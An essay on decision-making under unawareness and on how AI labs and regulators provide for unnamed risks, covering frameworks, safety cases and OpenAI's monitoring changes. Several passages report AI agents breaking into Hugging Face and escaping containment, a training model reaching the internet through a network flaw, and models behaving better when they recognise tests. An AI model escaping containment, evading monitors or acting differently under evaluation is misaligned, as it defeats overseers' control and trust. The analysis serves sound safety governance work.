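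dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tried to move this debate beyond an exchange of intuitions by building simulated agents and comparing them. A simulation can show which habits work in a specified world. But the programmer has to decide what surprises the world contains, so it can't tell us whether the real world contains surprises of the same kind.

Another critic, Ngo, points out that people never have complete models, even for simple decisions, yet we don't call them clueless. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, as comparisons of total consequences do. The cook's decision doesn't depend on such choices, because no sensible way of filling in the details makes dinner likely to kill her guests.

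Soares argues that we have to act anyway, and that every action is a bet. He says that if he had to name an exact minute with a gun to his head, he would pick as well as he could. But having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose one action over another. Someone who must pick one of two identical tins in a shop will pick one, and it would be odd to ask what justified her choice.

Another objection is that incomparable options let people lose money through trades that each seem acceptable. Suppose someone owns A plus £1, and finds B incomparable both with that and with A alone. She may swap A plus £1 for B and then B for A, which leaves her £1 poorer. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes she must judge each trade without regard to earlier ones. She could refuse the second trade because she remembers what she gave up in the first.

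### Rules of thumb

Thorstad and Mogensen suggested in 2020 that people can compare actions using heuristics, or rules of thumb, without calculating expected values. A club chess player can't see what a grandmaster sees, but she will play better if she follows rules such as "bring your pieces out early" and "castle before you attack", even if she couldn't say what each move leads to.

DiGiovanni accepts that people can use heuristics without calculating anything, but he asks for a reason to think that a given rule leads to better total consequences. A chess player has such a reason because people have recorded who won millions of games, but no one has a record of actions and their total consequences. Rules such as "prevent obvious disasters" have worked well for towns and hospitals, but that is evidence about their effects there, not about their total consequences.

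Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, proposes the heuristic of preferring simple, robust arguments to complex, fragile ones. This would at least stop people from changing their plans whenever somebody thinks of an ingenious new scenario. However, simple arguments can conflict. "AI could cure diseases, so we should speed it up" is about as simple as "AI could kill us, so we should slow it down". A government in 1950 would also have been wrong to dismiss nuclear winter just because it depends on a fairly long chain of causes.

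### Acting as if we weren't clueless

Some critics accept that the argument may be sound but say it makes no practical difference. They argue that if we are clueless, no action is better than any other, so we lose nothing by following our best guess, and that if we aren't, our best guess is probably the right choice.

DiGiovanni mainly replies that we still have other reasons for acting if we are clueless. Suppose a woman has to choose between giving her savings to AI safety research and paying for her brother's medical treatment. If impartial reasons don't favor either option, loyalty may give her enough reason to help her brother, so she could lose something important by acting as if she weren't clueless. Someone could object that the stakes for humanity are so large that even a small chance of not being clueless should decide her choice. But then she has to compare her duty to her brother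 with a benefit that exists only if the philosophical argument for cluelessness is wrong, and there is no agreed way to do that.

What people should do also depends on where the argument goes wrong. If its normative premise is wrong, and people may justify an action by the consequences they aren't clueless about, then arguably they should concentrate on nearer effects. If instead they should form best guesses about everything, they should look for as many unusual considerations as possible. If unawareness counts against most projects but not against saving money until people know more, they should save. People should therefore carry on as before only if they were already following the correct alternative.

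### What the 2026 competition changed

The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument in 2026. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize of $2,500, and Magnus Vinding and a writer who used the name Impartial Partially won $1,500 each. The judges didn't award a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is limited evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with some of its key points.

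Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, shows that people can have justified preferences even if they accept wide ranges. Suppose a woman thinks that the probability of some statement could be anything from 10% to 90%. She can take a bet that pays 100 if the statement is true, a bet that pays 100 if it is false, or a certain 40. The expected value of each bet ranges from 10 to 90, so she can't compare either with the 40. But she can toss a coin to decide which bet to take. If p is the probability that the statement is true, her expected value is:

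0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

This is 50 whatever p is, so tossing the coin beats the certain 40 under every distribution, and she has a justified preference after all. Thornley advises avoiding actions that aren't best under any distribution, and choosing one that is better than all the others under at least one distribution.

It is hard to tell which real actions these are. Thornley suggested asking whether we could ever, on careful reflection, rank an action above its closest neighbours, for example whether a donation of $5.00 could be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5.00 might be as good as its neighbours, in which case failing the test would be no reason to reject it. Thornley agreed and returned to asking whether we could conclude on reflection that the action is best or joint best of all those available, which is much harder to answer.

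Clifton also thinks that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution but terrible under another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's example therefore refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it leaves many of the important choices open.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, attacks the maximality rule because a single distribution can block a verdict that all the others support. He would prefer a comparison that comes in degrees, and one of his examples is:

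degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If A's expected value runs from −10 to 50 and B's from −20 to 30, the midpoints are 20 and 5 and the half-widths are 30 and 25. The degree is the difference between the midpoints divided by the sum of the half-widths, which is 15/55, or about 0.27 in favour of A. Maximality might not rank either action above the other.

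Clifton objected that the result can change when we add something that will happen whichever action we choose. Vinding gave an example of this himself, in which Z is the extra event and the rows are four probability distributions:

| | A | B | Z | A and Z | B and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
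| Midpoint of the range | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint on its own, but B has the higher one once Z is included. Vinding thinks this reversal may be acceptable, since neither action is better under every distribution, and he doesn't insist on this formula. It still seems a serious drawback, because Z would happen whichever action we chose and so gives no reason to switch. DiGiovanni has the more basic worry that we can't locate the midpoints if we can't say even roughly where the ranges end.

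### Robust decision making

People who have to act usually need a procedure, even if philosophers haven't settled whether it is justified. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research institute RAND set out one for long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Robust decision making looks for a strategy that does reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of the best strategy for the most likely one. An analyst can carry it out in five steps:

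1. List the possible strategies, the uncertain factors and the measures of success.
2. Use a computer model to work out how each strategy performs in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors.
3. Calculate each strategy's regret in each future, meaning how far it falls short of the best strategy there.
4. Find the conditions in which the most promising strategy does badly.
5. Improve the strategy to deal with those conditions, and repeat.

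Suppose a town by a river is deciding whether to build a flood wall. The numbers are regrets, so lower is better:

| Strategy | Floods stay the same | Higher floods | Much higher floods | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Build a low wall and raise it if necessary | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Build a high wall now | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The low wall is never far from the best choice, so the town can choose it without agreeing on the probability of higher floods. If the town took every probability seriously, maximality would not rank the low wall above or below either alternative.

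The procedure assumes that strategies that do well in the listed futures will also do well in unlisted ones. Suppose nobody has considered that water could rise through the ground and that a wall would hold it in. If the regret in that future is 0 for building nothing and 80 for either wall, then including it makes the largest regret 70 for building nothing and 80 for each wall, so the procedure would favor building nothing.

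Before relying on the result, analysts can test for this weakness by leaving out a few factors they already know about, choosing a strategy, then putting the factors back and checking whether the same strategy still leads. If it often doesn't, the strategy is robust only to the factors they thought of. Passing the test would be weaker evidence of robustness for superintelligence than for a river, because engineers know most of the important factors for a river and nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence.

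### Keeping options open

The ability to decide later has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can justify delaying an irreversible project. Suppose a dam would be worth 10 to a town, but there is a 20% chance that the valley contains something worth 40 that the dam would destroy. If the town builds now, the expected value is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. If it surveys the valley first, the delay reduces the dam's value to 8, but the town will build only if nothing is there. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is 4.4 more than that of building now.

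With unawareness, nobody can give a figure like the 20%. The town would have to assume that it will think of the important possibilities while it can still act on them, and that waiting won't have large unforeseen effects. A pause in AI training might give researchers time to discover a danger, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead.

Vinding argues that unawareness itself favours building up knowledge and resources, because much of their value lies in helping us respond to things we haven't thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that any real programme for doing this could have large side effects, for example on which values become permanent, and that these could outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni also argues that even if more thought would lead someone to an action that is better than doing nothing, this doesn't justify the extra thought if she can't compare that action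 with what she would have done otherwise.

Delay fails if nobody learns anything relevant to the decision before the deadline, or if the options disappear in the meantime. People who choose to wait can write down beforehand what they hope to learn, by when, and which options they expect to still have. Without such a list, they can easily mistake putting off a decision for keeping options open.

### Searching for crucial considerations

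Bostrom calls an idea a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn our conclusion about what to do, not just adjust it. Someone who has never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up superintelligence so that it can cure diseases. Learning about the problem might convince her to slow it down. She might then change her mind again when she realises that a slowdown in her country would let another country lead. If she stopped looking for new considerations after any of these steps, she could spend years working in the wrong direction.

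Searching for such ideas helps only if it brings people closer to the right answer. For that to happen, there can't be too many important considerations left to find, and humans must be able to understand them. Searching won't find any that are inexpressible.

A research group can check its progress by keeping a dated list of the considerations it discovers and marking those that reversed its conclusion. Suppose it has found 12 considerations, and four of them reversed its conclusion. If three of the reversals were among the first six considerations and one was among the last six, the group's view may be settling. If there were two in each half, the list shows no sign of settling, and the group should expect its present conclusion to change again. A period with few reversals is only encouraging if the group was still looking hard for new considerations, preferably with the help of people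 who disagree with it.

As a broader test, DiGiovanni suggests studying forecasting methods in fields where people discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods hold up best as such discoveries become more frequent. Those methods would be better candidates for forecasting a world with superintelligence, though that world might still fall outside the range of conditions tested.

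### Narrowing the goal

Someone can also set aside the consequences she is clueless about and decide based on the rest, which philosophers call bracketing. A donor would then fund mosquito nets because they save children now, and leave out the effects on distant generations. Bracketing needn't exclude extreme risks from AI, since the death of everyone alive today would be a near-term effect. But the donor would still need reasons to think that a particular project made that outcome less likely.

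Bracketing can give different answers depending on whether we start with individuals or with groups. Suppose action A would clearly be worse than B for one person. We can't tell whether any one of the others would gain or lose from A, but everyone taken together would clearly be better off under A. In top-down bracketing, we use the largest group for which there is a clear answer, which favours A. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each individual first and ignore those for whom there is no clear answer, which favours B.

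Impartial Partially's prize-winning essay defends the bottom-up version by arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the essay made DiGiovanni more favourable to bottom-up bracketing, though he finds it even more plausible that these reasons come from moments in people's lives. He also doubted that bracketing would guide many real decisions. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the donor could be clueless again. Mogensen objected that the verdict can also depend on whether we identify people by name or by a description such as "whoever would be worst off if we chose B".

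Bracketing assumes that we may leave unconceived effects out of a decision, even if they are large. One sign of trouble is that the verdict changes when we repeat the comparison with different units, such as moments in people's lives or regions of the world instead of whole people. Another is that an effect the decision-maker set aside harms the people the decision was meant to help. For example, a farmer who considers only this year's harvest may use a pesticide that protects it but kills the insects that pollinate next year's crop, and will notice the mistake when that crop fails.

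## How laboratories and regulators provide for unnamed risks

Developers and regulators have to write safety rules before they know everything that could go wrong. A food inspector has the same problem on a smaller scale. She can tell a restaurant owner to keep his refrigerator below a certain temperature, and anyone with a thermometer can check that he does. She can also tell him to find out what in his kitchen might make people ill. That second rule covers dangers she has never heard of, but she can't easily tell whether he has looked hard enough. He also has a reason not to look too hard, because fixing whatever he finds will cost him money.

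Some rules for advanced AI list dangers and set a threshold for each, and others require the developer to search for dangers that aren't on the list.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has four thresholds. An AI system reaches one of them if it could:

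- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
- plausibly carry out sabotage, in an organisation that relies heavily on it, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself

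The policy leaves some room for other dangers. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which has to explain how the company chose the threats it assessed and cover the listed ones "at a minimum". Anthropic can therefore add threats, but the policy doesn't require it to look for them. Outside reviewers of a report judge, among other things, whether it contains enough information to assess "the identified risks". They can also point out missing risks, though that isn't one of their assigned tasks.

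The research threshold comes closest to covering unnamed dangers because it depends on the speed of progress rather than on a particular harm. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, which makes a ninefold improvement. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). People could measure this acceleration without knowing what the faster research would discover, but it would give no warning of an unfamiliar danger that arrived at the normal pace.

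OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new pathways. The Critical threshold therefore allows for unfamiliar methods, but only within the three areas.

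OpenAI can add an area only if it finds that the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means somebody can identify a causal pathway to the harm. These conditions sensibly keep the company from pursuing every vague worry. But the forecaster of 1700 could not have identified a pathway to nuclear winter or measured anything related to it, so under these conditions she could not have added it to her framework either.

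In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version has a more general risk assessment instead. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had also dropped mass manipulation and disinformation from its list of critical risks. It planned to address them through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its products.

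Lists do make a company's announcements easier to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had defined the threshold beforehand, so outsiders knew what the announcement meant and that stronger safeguards had to follow.

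The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. The 2025 framework also names several "research categories" that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed signs of both. OpenAI had therefore already named much of what happened, but it had not decided what level of either behaviour would require action.

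### The search required by the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to search for further risks. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most advanced models and specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sets out a procedure for finding others:

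1. List risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. Use what is known about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific advisers.
3. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
4. Decide which risks are systemic, meaning roughly that they come from the most capable models and could do damage on a large scale, and assess them along with the specified four.

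CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must go through the whole process before major decisions such as a release, and repeat it until every identified risk is acceptable.

The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of measuring an ability they chose in advance. This may help more with unfamiliar dangers than the list does, because an evaluator can notice odd behaviour before anyone has a name for it.

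A developer who finds nothing new still complies if the search was good enough. The Code often sets this standard at the state of the art, which is demanding where good methods exist, but the best available method for finding dangers that nobody has conceived of may not be very good. The heading "society as a whole" doesn't help much, because it is broad enough to include an unnamed danger but doesn't help anyone identify it, just as "war" included nuclear winter before anyone had thought of it.

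The specified risks have probably had a clearer effect. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet particular regulatory obligations, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is a tracked area in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its tracked areas, so regulators seem to have led the company to cover it again.

Even a good search leaves regulators unsure when to act on what it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an evidence dilemma: governments that act on early evidence may impose measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. The report also discusses making society more resilient, which doesn't require naming the danger first. For example, spare beds and a generator prepare a hospital for almost any disaster, but they help only if the hospital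 survives and its staff still control it.

### Safety cases

Under a threshold rule, a developer can go ahead until somebody shows that the system has reached the threshold. If a safety case is required, the developer must first show that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If nobody knows whether the system is safe, the developer can't make that argument and so can't deploy the system yet. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

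*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. For example, a developer might claim that a model in training can't damage anything outside the laboratory, and could support this with three smaller claims: the model lacks the skill to escape, monitors would detect an attempt, and the network would block the attempt if the monitors failed. For each smaller claim, the developer would give evidence, such as test results, and state the conditions under which the claim holds.

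Critics of the case then look for doubts that would undermine it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed expressing confidence as the number of doubts answered out of the number identified. A developer who has answered 9 of 10 doubts has a confidence of 9 out of 10. If a new critic raises 5 more, it falls to 9 out of 15, although the system hasn't changed. A developer could also score 3 out of 3 by inviting few critics. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly people looked for doubts.

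The main difficulty with using a safety case against unnamed risks is that nobody can answer an objection that no one has raised. A developer can partly avoid this by using arguments that don't mention particular harms. If a model is too weak to do much of anything, or can't affect the world outside its test environment, it doesn't matter which harms the developer has failed to imagine.

Both arguments become weaker as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a research threshold in an earlier version of its policy, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The agents in OpenAI's July test got around their containment. An argument that a model can't escape depends on a list of possible escape routes, which may also be incomplete.

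The companies have nevertheless moved towards safety cases. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic calls lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future systems and instead states what a developer should have to argue. But most of these arguments concern the four named thresholds, and Anthropic presents them as recommendations for the industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

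On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in one respect by calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A safety argument made only before release would come too late if the model attacked somebody during testing. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

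### How car engineers look for unknown hazards

Some industries have a procedure for reducing what they don't know. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. An automatic braking system may work exactly as its engineers designed it and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

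| Area | Example for automatic braking | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | A car ahead slows down in daylight | Confirm that it stays safe |
| Known and unsafe | Low sun blinds the camera | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown and unsafe | None until somebody finds one | Search for scenarios |
| Unknown and safe | None until somebody finds one | Nothing, though the search will turn some up |

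The aim is to make both unsafe areas small enough to accept. Simplified, the procedure is:

1. Describe what the system should do and where people will use it.
2. Work out how it could cause harm, and which conditions could trigger this.
3. Change the design, or limit where the system operates, until the known risks are acceptable.
4. Test the known scenarios to check that the changes work.
5. Search for unknown scenarios by driving on real roads, combining conditions at random in simulations, and studying accidents.
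6. Estimate the remaining risk, compare it with a limit set beforehand, and keep monitoring the cars after release.

Suppose a test car brakes hard on a motorway because of a life-size picture of a cyclist on the back of a van. This scenario moves from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe. Once the engineers teach the system to tell pictures from cyclists, the scenario becomes known and safe. They then look for similar scenarios, such as reflections in shop windows.

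#### Estimating what remains

Engineers can't count the scenarios they haven't found, but they can estimate how often these cause harm. If harmful events happen independently at an average rate r per mile, the chance of driving T miles without one is e^(−rT). For this chance to be 5%, r has to be about 3/T. So if a fleet drives T miles without a harmful event, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below:

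r < 3 / T

Judging self-driving cars by their record on the road covers every cause of harm, including those nobody has thought of, but it requires a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

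Another estimate concerns novelty instead of harm. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / T

Here T is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 5,000 difficult situations, and 20 kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 20/5,000, or 0.4%. This is because a record picked at random from the 5,000 has a 0.4% chance of being the only one of its kind. Unlike some of the earlier rules for novelty, the formula doesn't require choosing α and θ, but it has the same limits otherwise.

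#### Why this is harder for AI

A braking system has one job, and engineers can specify the roads and weather in which it should work. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so nobody can say what a representative test would be. A new model may also behave so differently that the record of earlier models no longer applies.

The formula for harm assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful for agents that act together, as those in July did. It isn't clear whether to count a joint attack as one event or hundreds. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, whereas a road looks the same whether or not anybody is testing a car on it.

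The most serious problem is that engineers have to notice a harmful event in order to count it. If they notice only a share d of harmful events, the limit becomes:

r < 3 / (d × T)

After 3 million test runs with no harm detected, the estimated upper limit on the rate of harm is one event per million runs if monitors notice every harmful event, and two per million if they notice half. People who crash usually know it, so monitoring can catch nearly all serious road accidents. But it might catch almost no cases of a harm that nobody has a concept of, and then no number of clean runs would be strong evidence of safety. Engineers also improve their estimates by learning from accidents, which isn't possible if the first accident is a global catastrophe.

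### What OpenAI added after the break-in

Most of the changes that followed the July incident were at OpenAI, and they differ in how far they depend on naming a danger in advance:

| 2026 | Change | Does somebody have to name the danger first? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Monitoring of all training and tests in which the strongest models use tools | Partly, because monitors look for certain kinds of behaviour |
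| September | Guidelines for safety cases during training | Partly, because critics have to think of objections |
| October | New principles for how models should behave | No, but it depends on how the model applies them |
| November | Outside assessors inside the company | Partly, because each has an assigned subject |
| November | No live internet access during frontier training | No |

OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring didn't cover all training runs and other work in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. The new monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and use about 20% as much computing power as the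 models they monitor. If a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so doubt is a reason to stop, as it is with a safety case.

OpenAI soon had to stop again after a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to reach the internet on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. This works against any danger, including one nobody predicted, as long as somebody notices it in time.

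The October change was to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it around five values, partly to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations. A value such as honesty may cover cases that no list of rules would mention. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new text.

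In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce's assignment fits that hope best, since it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo's assignment is narrower. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone would detect it.

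Anthropic's changes are harder to connect with the incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report, mentions that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

The same report covers OpenAI's proposal, published by 1 December, to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's leaders argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. The proposal addresses outcomes beyond our concepts more directly than any threshold for a named danger.

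OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to each word that actually comes next, then:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Limits based on perplexity don't require anyone to name a harm, which is their appeal for unnamed risks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next limit. OpenAI also hasn't settled who would enforce the limits.

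### Signs that a provision is empty

An organisation can promise to watch for new risks without doing so. One sign is that nobody has the job of looking for them. Anthropic's policy lists six duties for its Responsible Scaling Officer, including proposing updates "as needed", but looking for new threats isn't among them. The list isn't exhaustive, so somebody at the company may do this anyway. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company maintains that the team still exists.

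Assessors also need access to whoever might know about a problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks employees are the ones who tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

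Another sign is that nothing has to happen when someone finds a new danger. A useful clause specifies who decides what to do about a reported danger that fits no category, how long they have, and what stops in the meantime. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises such delays only in certain competitive situations, although it remains free to pause in others. Neither the original policy nor version 3.4 sets a deadline for dealing with a danger outside its thresholds.

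The lack of a record of additions to the list is also a bad sign. Anthropic does well here, because its changelog goes back to 2023. Readers can see that the company added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for weapons programmes in 2025, and that it downgraded one for AI systems that copy themselves. In March 2025 it also promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but version 3.4 no longer contains that promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* likewise keeps goals that the company has since met or changed.

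A search for hazards can be poor even when it is documented at length. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, ran to many pages. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

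An organisation could test its provision for unnamed risks with a drill. Outsiders would secretly give a test system a harmful behaviour that fits none of the listed categories, then see whether anybody reports it, whether the report stops anything, and whether the list changes. A failed drill would show that the provision doesn't work, but a pass would be weaker evidence that it does, because the outsiders can only plant a danger they have thought of.
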